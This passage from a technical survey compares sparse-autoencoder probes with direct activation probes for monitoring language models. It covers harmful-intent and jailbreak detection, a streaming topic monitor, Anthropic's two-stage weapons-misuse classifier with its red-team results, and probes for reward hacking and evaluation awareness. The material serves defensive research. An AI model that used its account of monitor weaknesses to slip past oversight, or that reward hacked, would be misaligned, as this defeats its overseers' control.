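Arora and colleagues questioned whether tracing needs a dictionary of features. A circuit is the set of components that together produce a behaviour, and researchers had turned to SAEs partly because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output to the residual stream, which mixes its neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before that mixing, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

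The researchers' main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their attribution to the difference between the two words' logits, kept the top ones, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the difference remained. With RelP, keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the difference, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of it. These neurons performed as well as SAE features in circuits of similar size.

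The researchers then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The target this time was the sum of the five highest logits. The method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

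Using neurons to explain a reply requires no extra training, and the resulting graph has no error nodes, because the neurons are part of the model itself. But the main test used short, templated sentences, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A neuron can also have a large effect on a reply without having a single clear meaning. This matters more for a monitor that has to interpret the same neuron in every conversation than for an analyst who is tracing one answer and can test each neuron's effect on it.

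## Choosing between features and direct probes

Unlike an analyst tracing one answer, a monitor only has to separate bad cases from harmless ones. If the builder has labelled examples of the target behaviour, a direct probe can do this without an SAE. In most published comparisons, direct probes have done at least as well as SAE probes, which are classifiers trained on SAE features.

### What an SAE can add to a classifier

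An SAE probe is closer to a direct probe than it looks. If we leave out the function σ, which removes weak matches, each feature is w_i · h + b_i, where w_i is the feature's row in the encoder. A classifier that gives feature i the weight c_i then computes

Σ c_i (w_i · h + b_i) = (Σ c_i w_i) · h + Σ c_i b_i

The right-hand side is a direct probe with weights Σ c_i w_i, so a direct probe could learn the same rule, apart from the effect of σ.

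The SAE can still help in two ways. First, σ sets weak matches to zero, so they don't add up over a long message. Second, a probe that uses a few SAE features has fewer weights to fit. In Llama 3.1 8B, h contains 4,096 numbers, and a direct probe has to fit a weight for each. An SAE probe with 16 features fits only 16 weights, so it is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in a small training set. Many researchers therefore expected SAE probes to do better when labelled examples were scarce or unreliable, or when the monitor had to work on new kinds of text.

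### Tests on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this expectation on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and read its activations on the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they ranked features by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression on those. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

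The researchers wanted to know whether adding SAE probes to the direct probes would help. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing the method on the test data would have favoured the set with more options.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve scores at any setting, although the procedure picked them for up to 40 tasks. The researchers also mislabeled up to half of the training examples. Because the validation labels were then wrong too, they compared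 one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations, and again found no advantage for the SAE probe.

To test the probes on new kinds of text, they trained them on eight tasks and changed the test examples, for instance by translating them. The SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression did. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

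### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test much closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, whether or not the model refused. The 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's refusals. The 3,850 final test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some were harmless requests about harmful-looking text, such as requests for synonyms of its key words.

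The direct probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features were almost perfect on prompts like those in training, but clearly worse than the direct probe on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

To test whether the SAE was losing information, the researchers trained a probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of h. The AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. With the SAE trained further on chats, the drop on new prompts was 0.039. The reconstruction error therefore contained information that mattered mainly on new prompts, where monitoring is most needed.

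Because the direct probe was almost perfect in this test, SAE probes could hardly have done better. The result still shows that a builder with similar data doesn't need an SAE to detect harmful intent. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which direct probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

The result's implications for SAEs in general are less clear. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may lack some of the features needed to represent it. An SAE can also represent misleading cues just as well as the concept itself, so a probe that uses few features may still use the wrong ones. In a discussion of the results, Sam Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed a model's activations might not produce probes that generalised much better. If he is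 right, the test is a reasonable way to choose a monitor, but a poor measure of how well SAEs capture a model's concepts.

### Choosing a feature by its label

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote passages that contained it. The test set also included passages that used a related word in a different sense. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. The table gives AUROC averaged over two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

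| Method | Uses labelled examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the passage | No | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen by its score on the training examples | Yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | No | 0.695 |

Difference in means is a direct probe that needs almost no training. Its weights are the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones.

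The largest gap between SAE methods came from how the researchers chose the feature. Choosing it by label gave 0.695, while using 144 examples to choose it from the same dictionary gave 0.917. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to the automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader concepts. A builder who uses a single feature should therefore choose it by testing candidates on labelled examples.

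The benchmark results are probably weak evidence about behaviours that lack telltale words. A classifier that only counted words scored almost as well as the better SAE method, which suggests that the generated passages often contained words that gave away the concept. *AxBench* also found that SAEs did poorly at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that finding, but a feature's usefulness for steering is separate from its usefulness for detection.

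### Safety classification with all the features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. Their tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic messages. They summed each feature's activations over all the tokens of a text, then replaced the sum with 1 if it was greater than 1 and with 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then classified the text using these ones and zeros, one for each feature in the dictionary.

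The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The SAE probes generally scored above 0.8 and often beat both a probe on the last token's raw activations and a classifier based on word counts. For toxicity in several languages, the SAE probes scored 0.85–0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80–0.85 for the direct probe.

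A classifier trained on English also worked on other languages, but its F1 was 15–20% lower than when the classifier was trained on the language itself. In these transfer tests, the full set of features gave the highest individual scores, but its results varied widely. A short list of features, chosen by how much they differed between classes, did better on average. Someone who can't test a monitor on every language it will be used for may prefer the short list because its results were steadier.

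In another experiment, features from the 2B model were about as good as the 9B chat model's own features at predicting whether the 9B model would answer a question correctly. This suggests that a small reader model can be enough for some monitors. However, both sets of features may have tracked how hard the question was, which a reader model can estimate without access to the larger model's internal state.

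### Personal data in production traffic

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from a system that the Japanese technology company Rakuten deployed for its AI agents. The system finds personal data in users' messages so that Rakuten can filter it out before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes the tests. To keep customers' personal data out of the training set, Goodfire trained the classifiers only on synthetic messages. It then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese.

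The classifiers ran on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, used as a reader, and labelled each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire trained its own SAE, with 32,768 features, on English and Japanese text. It compared SAE probes with several direct probes and with DeBERTa, a smaller language model it fine-tuned for the task.

The SAE probe had higher recall than all the direct probes, with an especially large advantage on real messages. It matched DeBERTa, a small model trained for the job, at finding the exact boundaries of a piece of personal data, but did worse when finding at least half of the piece counted as a success. These results favour SAE probes over direct probes, but not over training a small model.

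Goodfire argues for probes partly on cost. Once a reader is running, adding another probe takes very little extra compute and leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas extending a fine-tuned model means retraining it or running a second one. Goodfire estimated that its probe cost a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1 for comparable accuracy. Its commercial page puts the low end of the saving at 15 times instead of 10. Direct probes on the same reader offer almost the same saving. Reading Llama's activations also worked much better than asking Llama for the answer, with an F1 of 96% compared with 51%.

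Goodfire sells interpretability tools and built this system for a client, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Rakuten's messages are private. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two Goodfire staff, also list detecting personal data among the tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. But Goodfire reported that DeBERTa matched or beat its own method, and it tested on real traffic, which few other comparisons have done.

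### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which tokens each classifier uses. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that SAE probes slightly outperformed direct probes at detecting biology-related misuse. They took each feature's maximum over the prompt. For the direct probe, they took the maximum of each number in the activation vector separately, which can destroy the signal. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and the probe's weights are (1, −1). The tokens score 6 and −6, so the maximum score is 6. Taking the maximum of each number first gives (3, 3), which scores 0.

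Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline affects the comparison. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes beat the direct probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all the tokens and the direct probes still read only the last one, SAE probes won on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when both kinds of probe could use either the last token or a pooled version, with attention pooling for the direct probes.

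Gallifant and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because their SAE probes used every token while their direct probe used only the last. The SAE probes may have done better simply because they used more of the message. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried replacing feature values with ones and zeros and found that this didn't help significantly. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and say that further work is needed to explain it.

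Pooling can't explain the Rakuten result, because every classifier there labelled individual tokens. Goodfire suggests several other reasons:

- Real messages may have differed more from the training data than the test sets in earlier studies did.
- Its SAE had eight times as many features as h has numbers, while earlier studies mostly used 32 times as many. A larger dictionary may split a concept into features so narrow that a small training set misses some of them.
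- Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support.

Goodfire's results give some support to the language explanation. On synthetic data, its SAE probes beat direct probes in Japanese and in mixed text but not in English alone. With wrong labels, though, they were generally better even in English, which contradicts what Kantamneni and colleagues found.

The type of classifier may also have contributed. Apart from the attention probes, the classifiers in Goodfire's main comparison were random forests and XGBoost, both built from decision trees that split on one number at a time. This suits SAE features better than raw activations, because one feature can represent one concept, while a concept's direction in raw activations usually mixes many of the numbers in h. But the attention probes can use such directions and still did worse than the SAE probe on real messages,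 so the type of classifier can't be the whole explanation.

Scarce data alone doesn't seem to give SAE probes an advantage, since Kantamneni and colleagues found none even with very few examples. A large difference between training data and real traffic is a better reason to try an SAE probe, but the evidence is mixed. The SAE probe did better than the direct probe on Rakuten's messages but worse on Google DeepMind's new jailbreaks. In either situation, a builder has to test both methods on a sample of real messages.

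### Discovering a problem and detecting it

An SAE can be useful before anyone knows which distinction to label, whereas a direct probe learns only the distinction in its training labels. While preparing their test of harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training any probes. The direct probe outperformed the SAE on the cleaned data, but the SAE had helped to clean it.

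Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text but often didn't match the dataset's labels. Many of the mismatched sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. In a random sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

When the researchers checked, logistic regression on the raw activations identified many of the same errors. They could also learn what a direct probe responded to by running it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages. An SAE still has two advantages for this work. Platforms such as Neuronpedia already provide examples and labels for many features, and an SAE can separate patterns that a single probe would combine into one score.

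Partly because of these experiences, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that their team would give SAE research a lower priority. They didn't consider their own result decisive, but other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simple methods, and there were few convincing successes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concluded that further work on current SAEs needs more successful applications to justify it, though a future version might prove useful.

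Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, explains the reasoning in more detail. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. It came to think that these measures were weak evidence of whether SAEs were useful, and that it would have learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. It now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and direct probes, and adding complexity only when those fail. It still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover unexpected things inside a model, but advises researchers who know what they are looking for to build a dataset instead.

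*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the change with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often detected that it was being tested. Anthropic reduced this using a direction computed from contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not work better. In a companion post, Google DeepMind recommends direct probes as a first layer of monitoring that takes little compute, and lists SAEs among the tools that can suggest explanations for a model's behaviour.

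Discovery has limits too, because an SAE can reveal only what its dictionary contains. *Making Linear Probes Interpretable* describes an attempt to build a readable probe from SAE features to distinguish American from Chinese cars. The attempt failed because the dictionary had no suitable features. A direct probe might still have found the distinction in the raw activations.

### Explaining an alert from a direct probe

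A builder doesn't have to give up readable explanations to use a direct probe. At each token, h is the sum of the active features' directions, a constant and the reconstruction error. Substituting this into the probe's score gives

w · h + b = Σ f_i (w · v_i) + w · (h − ĥ) + (w · b_dec + b)

Here v_i is feature i's direction. The first term splits part of the score among the active features, the second is the part the SAE can't explain, and the third is the same for every token.

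Suppose the alert threshold is 3 and a token scores 4.1. A phishing feature has an activation of 3, and its match with the probe is 0.8, so it contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. A feature for urgent requests has an activation of 2 and a match of 0.35, so it contributes 0.7. The reconstruction error adds 0.8 and the constant adds 0.2. A reviewer can see that phishing was the main reason for the alert. If the error had contributed most of the score, the features would not explain the alert. Google DeepMind's test of reconstructions suggests that the error is more likely to dominate on unfamiliar text.

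The same formula works for a mean over tokens, because the mean of the scores is the sum of the mean contributions. For an attention probe, the explanation also has to show which tokens received the most weight.

This approach keeps the direct probe's accuracy, but the rule still uses thousands of weights. If an auditor has to approve the whole rule in advance, an SAE probe with a few well-tested features is easier to inspect. The builder can measure any loss in performance by comparing the SAE probe's recall with the direct probe's.

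### Which method to start with

| Situation | Starting point | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Known behaviour, labelled examples, no explanation needed | Direct probe | Recall on real messages at an acceptable false-positive rate |
| Known behaviour, labelled examples, a reviewer must see the reason for an alert | Direct probe, with its score split among SAE features | Share of the score that comes from reconstruction error |
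| Known behaviour, labelled examples, an auditor must approve the rule | SAE probe with a few tested features | Recall lost compared with a direct probe |
| Known behaviour, no labelled examples | Synthetic examples, then both kinds of probe | Results on real messages labelled by hand |
| Unknown behaviour | SAE features that differ between groups of conversations | Reading the conversations behind each difference |

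A builder who has no labelled examples can often generate synthetic ones cheaply. Wu and colleagues' synthetic examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so 144 of them cost less than one cent. Labelling real messages for the final test takes more work but is essential, because synthetic examples can contain telltale words that real messages lack. If real cases are rare, the builder can use a promising SAE feature to find candidates to label. The test set should also include randomly chosen messages, because searching only with the feature would leave out the cases it misses.

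When SAE features reveal a previously unknown behaviour, the builder can define it, label examples and train a direct probe on them. The probe can then produce the alerts without the SAE.

To compare the two kinds of probe fairly, the builder trains both on the same tokens from the same messages and tries several pooling rules and classifiers for each. The builder then chooses the best version of each on validation data, sets its threshold on ordinary messages, and uses the test data only once. The final choice should be based on recall at a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate, not on AUROC, the main measure in three of these studies. The comparison should also include a fine-tuned small model, which did as well as the SAE probe or better in Goodfire's own test.

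## Building a monitor that runs while the model writes

The comparisons so far mostly used finished messages, which a detector can read in full before scoring them. A monitor that has to interrupt a reply must score it after every token, without knowing what comes next. It also has to keep up with the model, use a threshold set in advance, and trigger a useful action when a score crosses that threshold.

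### Scoring an unfinished reply

Some pooling rules don't work partway through a reply. The mean over the whole reply and turn-averaged features are available only at the end. The maximum so far, the count so far and a rolling mean over recent tokens are available at every token. An attention rule also works, because the monitor can keep two running totals for each conversation and update them with each new token:

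N_t = N_{t−1} + exp(q · h_t)(v · h_t)

D_t = D_{t−1} + exp(q · h_t)

The score so far is N_t / D_t, so the monitor never has to go back to earlier tokens.

An exponential moving average takes even less memory. If s_t is the detector's score for token t, the smoothed score is

e_t = α s_t + (1 − α) e_{t−1}

The monitor stores one number per conversation, e, and α sets how quickly the effect of old tokens fades. Suppose α is 1/8, the alert threshold is 4, and ordinary tokens score 0. A single token with a score of 8 raises e to 1. A run of tokens that each score 8 raises e to 3.9 after five tokens and 4.4 after six, so the alert comes on the sixth. A smaller α would suppress more stray spikes but delay real alerts.

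A monitor that acts the first time its running score crosses the threshold is using the highest running score in the reply. The score has more chances to cross the threshold in a longer reply, so false alarms become more likely, even if each running score is an average. The builder should therefore set the threshold using the highest running score that each ordinary reply reaches, not its final score.

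Two teams set their thresholds in different ways. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, chose thresholds at which a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public set of conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one of these classifiers flagged only 0.038%, so a threshold set on public chats gives only a rough idea of the alert rate in use. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data:

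Σ w_i × error_i / Σ w_i

Here error_i is the error rate on one dataset. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. To write down the weights, a builder has to decide how many missed attacks a false alarm is worth.

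The builder also has to decide what happens after an alert. The system can stop the reply, pause it while a second detector checks it, or let it continue and notify a person. Stopping the reply doesn't take back words that the user has already seen. The system can hold back each token until the monitor has scored it and the next few, but at 50 tokens per second, holding back 20 tokens delays the first words by 0.4 seconds.

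### TopicScope, a topic label for every token

Mallagundla and Patel, from the company Mercity, describe a complete monitor of this kind, called TopicScope. It labels each token of a reply with one of seven business topics: enterprise documents, general news, customer service, legal, financial, human resources or healthcare. A company with a billing assistant could use the labels to notice when a reply turns into legal advice. TopicScope reads SAE features from the same model that writes the reply, either Gemma 3 1B or Gemma 3 4B.

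For training data, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000 conversations, each with one prompt and one reply, and marked where each topic started and ended. The replies averaged 675 words, and most covered more than one topic. A quarter of the multi-topic conversations changed topic without a phrase such as "On a separate note", to discourage the detector from relying on such phrases.

Each conversation goes through Gemma in prefill. At each of the model's last ten layers, a Gemma Scope 2 SAE has 16,384 features, of which TopicScope normally keeps 150. The resulting 1,500 values per token go to a small detector that outputs a topic. Mallagundla and Patel trained three kinds:

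- A gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates a fixed-size summary of the conversation with each token, so its cost per token stays constant.
- A convolutional network uses only the latest 379 tokens.
- A small Transformer can use every earlier token, but its cost rises as the conversation gets longer.

### Which features to keep

TopicScope's designers compared four ways of choosing the features. One of them, summation, keeps the 150 features in each layer with the largest total activation over the training tokens. It doesn't use the topic labels, so it can fill the list with features that activate strongly on every topic.

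The F-statistic compares how much a feature's average differs between topics with how much the feature varies within each topic:

F = [Σ_k n_k (f̄_k − f̄)² / (K − 1)] / [Σ_k Σ_t (f_t − f̄_k)² / (N − K)]

K is the number of topics, n_k is the number of tokens in topic k, and N is the total number of tokens. f̄_k is the feature's average on topic k, f̄ is its average on all tokens, and the inner sum runs over the tokens in topic k. The example below has two topics with three tokens each.

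| Feature | Legal tokens | Healthcare tokens | Sum | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 52, 54 | 51, 52, 53 | 312 | 0 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 15 | 13.5 |

Summation would choose A, which has the same average on both topics and so can't separate them. The F-statistic would choose B.

Group lasso fits a linear classifier to all the features at once. Each feature has seven weights, one per topic, and a penalty pushes all seven towards zero together, which removes the feature unless it improves the classifier enough. Fitting the features together lets group lasso skip one that mostly repeats another, whereas the F-statistic scores each feature separately and can select both.

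For each token, dynamic selection picks the 150 strongest features in each layer. Every feature that could be picked needs its own input to the detector, so the detector has about 54,000 inputs instead of 1,500.

The table shows how the choice affected the GRU on Gemma 3 4B. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the seven topics, measured on held-out conversations by GPT-5.6 Luna. Purity is the share of tokens in Gemma's own replies that the detector labelled with a topic the prompt had asked for.

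| Input to the GRU | Macro-F1 | Purity | Detector parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 87.4% | 69.4% | 2.1 million |
| F-statistic | 96.4% | 95.3% | 2.1 million |
| Group lasso | 96.3% | 96.7% | 2.1 million |
| Dynamic selection | 92.4% | 94.2% | 42.5 million |
| Raw activations | 96.3% | 95.3% | 20.7 million |

Summation was nine points worse than the F-statistic on GPT's text and 26 points worse on Gemma's, so a builder who tested only on GPT's text would have underestimated the problem. Testing on the smaller model would also have hidden it, because the summation GRU reached 94.5% there, only about two points behind.

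The 4B summation GRU depended heavily on layer 29. When Mallagundla and Patel set its inputs from that layer to zero, the overlap between its labels and the correct ones fell by 32.5 points. With features chosen by F-statistic, removing the most important layer lowered the overlap by only 1.2 points. The F-statistic is a sensible default because it needs only one pass over the training data, has no settings to tune, and came within 0.4 points of group lasso for every model and detector they tried.

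### Why training in prefill carries over to decode

Training in prefill is convenient because a finished conversation provides a label for every token. Gemma computes h the same way in decode, so the detector would receive the same features if Gemma generated one of the training replies itself after the same prompt.

Gemma's replies differ from GPT-5.6 Luna's. They averaged about 1,240 tokens, compared with 820 for GPT's, and were organised and worded differently. The detector will therefore carry over only if it handles unfamiliar text well, and the identical computation doesn't guarantee that it does. A detector can fail at this, as the summation GRU did.

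To test this, Mallagundla and Patel had Gemma answer 1,000 of the held-out prompts and ran the detectors, without retraining them, on its replies. With dynamic or label-selected features, purity was 90–98% for both models and all three kinds of detector.

Purity is a weaker measure than accuracy. Prompts asked for an average of 2.65 of the seven topics, so a detector that chose labels at random would score about 38%. A detector could also confuse two requested topics throughout a reply and still score 100%, so the researchers also measured full coverage, the share of replies in which every requested topic received at least a tenth of the tokens. The F-statistic GRU on the 4B model scored 82.2% on full coverage.

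A low coverage score can mean that the detector missed a topic or that Gemma never wrote about it. On GPT's replies, which covered every topic, even the summation detectors reached 95–99%. Mallagundla and Patel therefore attribute most of the gap to Gemma, which seems to skip topics when a prompt asks for several. This is plausible, but nobody labelled the tokens in Gemma's replies, so the test can't confirm it. It also can't show whether the detector changes its label at the right token, which matters if the monitor has to stop a reply as it goes off topic.

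### From topic labels to an alert

TopicScope outputs topics, which a monitor must still turn into alerts to keep an assistant within its scope. Adding up the probabilities of the forbidden topics at each token and smoothing the result with a moving average works better than alerting on any token with a forbidden topic. A macro-F1 of 96.4% corresponds to errors on roughly 3–4% of tokens, or about 45 tokens in a 1,240-token reply. Unless those errors happened to stay within the permitted topics, alerting on single tokens would flag most acceptable replies.

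The monitor also has no label for text outside its seven topics. When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk into replies, the detectors usually labeled them general news. For the F-statistic GRU on the 1B model, the share of "general news" labels that were correct fell from 84% to 61%. A billing assistant that started telling jokes might therefore trigger a news alert, or no alert if news was a permitted topic.

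Low confidence could reveal such text, but only for some detectors. Confidence separated the inserted text from the real reply with an AUROC of 83.5% for the F-statistic GRU on the 4B model, but only 51% for the convolutional network with dynamic features. Instead of relying on confidence, a builder can add an eighth class and train it on varied text from outside the seven topics.

Other tests changed the replies in ways that could reveal whether the detectors relied on shortcuts. When the topics in a reply were in a different order from the prompt, the Transformer's macro-F1 fell by up to 5.0 points. It had probably learned to rely on the prompt's order, because it has access to the whole prompt and every reply in the training data followed that order. The convolutional network lost no more than 1.1 points, probably because the prompt was usually outside its window. When the researchers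 removed one topic from a reply but left it in the prompt, the detectors still assigned that topic to 1–4% of tokens on average, and to 7–8% for enterprise documents.

These results come from one preprint by one company, with two small models and one random seed. All the labelled conversations are synthetic and have only one prompt and one reply, whereas assistants often drift off topic gradually over many turns. The paper doesn't compare TopicScope with a small text classifier, which would be a strong baseline because legal and medical texts use very different words.

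### What the monitor costs

The ten SAEs for the 4B model contain 839 million parameters. Half are in the decoders, which a monitor doesn't need because it doesn't rebuild h. The encoders contain 10 × 16,384 × 2,560 parameters, about 419 million. To compute the 1,500 selected features, the monitor needs only their encoder rows, which contain 1,500 × 2,560 = 3.84 million parameters.

This works because JumpReLU compares each feature with its own threshold. With a TopK SAE such as those in Qwen-Scope, the monitor would have to compute every feature to find out whether a selected one was among the strongest. Dynamic selection has the same problem.

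A common approximation is two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Cunningham and colleagues use it to estimate that Gemma 3 4B itself needs about 8 billion operations per token. The estimates in the table use the same rule for the parts of the monitor.

| Part | Parameters | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| All ten encoders | 419 million | 839 million |
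| Selected encoder rows | 3.84 million | 7.7 million |
| GRU on selected features | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| GRU on raw activations | 20.7 million | 41.4 million |

Running all the encoders would add about 10% to the model's own computation. The selected rows and the GRU together add about 0.15%, compared with 0.5% for the GRU on raw activations.

The GRU that reads SAE features needs 5.9 million parameters including the encoder rows, 3.5 times fewer than the 20.7 million for the GRU that reads raw activations. Without the encoder rows, it has 2.1 million. Much of the gap between 5.9 and 20.7 million comes from the design of the GRU, which, judging by its parameter count, has 768 weights for each input. If a layer first reduced the raw activations to 256 numbers, the raw GRU would have about 8 million parameters. Mallagundla and Patel didn't test that version, so its accuracy is unknown.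 Their Transformer needs 7.6 million parameters on raw activations and 5.2 million with SAE features, including the encoder rows.

Both versions are tiny next to the model, so computation alone is a weak reason to choose the SAE. A stronger reason is that every input is a feature someone can look up. The SAE could also help if the detector runs on a separate machine, because there would be less data to send. At two bytes per number, the 1,500 feature values take up 3 kilobytes per token, compared with 51 kilobytes for ten layers of raw activations. The paper gives parameter counts but no measurements of delay, so a builder would have to time the whole system under a realistic load, with a server generating tokens for many conversations at once and the monitor keeping a separate running state for each.

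### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Most published monitors for the largest models read raw activations rather than SAE features. The personal-data filter that Goodfire built for Rakuten uses SAE features, but it checks users' messages, so it doesn't have to run while the model writes a reply.

Anthropic's system screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe on raw activations from every layer of the model that writes the reply. The probe missed more attacks when it used fewer layers. It can take the user's request into account as it scores the reply.

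Unlike a probe that scores finished messages, such a probe has to score every token, even though its training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and an ordinary training loss would push the probe to score those sentences as harmful too.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by changing the loss. They first averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, giving a smoothed score z_t. They then weighted each token's loss by

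w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

with τ = 1, so the tokens that look most harmful count most. Suppose an exchange has three smoothed scores: −4, −4 and 3. Their weights are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.06, compared with 2.7 for a plain average, so the probe can call the first two tokens harmless at almost no cost. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 3.0 instead of 1.0. This heavier penalty makes sense because a single false alarm would block the rest of the reply.

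Both changes reduced the share of attacks that got through, and together they worked best. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, the probe almost matched a separate classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In the full system, the probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier and combines the two scores:

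z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5. The final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, so the classifier can outweigh the probe. Keeping the probe's score in the sum helps because the two detectors make partly different mistakes. On the same attacks, the probe's and classifier's scores agreed less than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers.

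Most of the compute saving comes from replacing the first stage with a probe. An earlier version used a separate small model there, which took about a third as much compute as the second stage and sent on 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, that version used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. The probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, or one eighth as much. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

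The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which means the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe sent on. The flag rate alone doesn't show how many of the flagged queries were harmful. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system, testers found one serious weakness, an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in substantial detail.

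### Watching agents for cheating

Other monitors look for misconduct by the model instead of misuse by its user. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. These probes also read raw activations. The researchers found a direction by subtracting the average activations on one set of simple synthetic code examples from the average on another.

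To check what the direction represents, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a machine-learning system that hid information in its images to cheat at a task. Neither shows a model cheating at code, so the direction probably captures something broader than the style of the training examples. The passages don't rule out that it responds to discussion of cheating as well as to cheating itself.

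Goodfire says the probes catch cases that another language model misses when it reads the model's written reasoning. In tests of three open models on three benchmarks, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples range from copying a remembered solution to recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. These differ in seriousness, so a builder would need to know which kind triggered an alert before deciding whether to stop a run.

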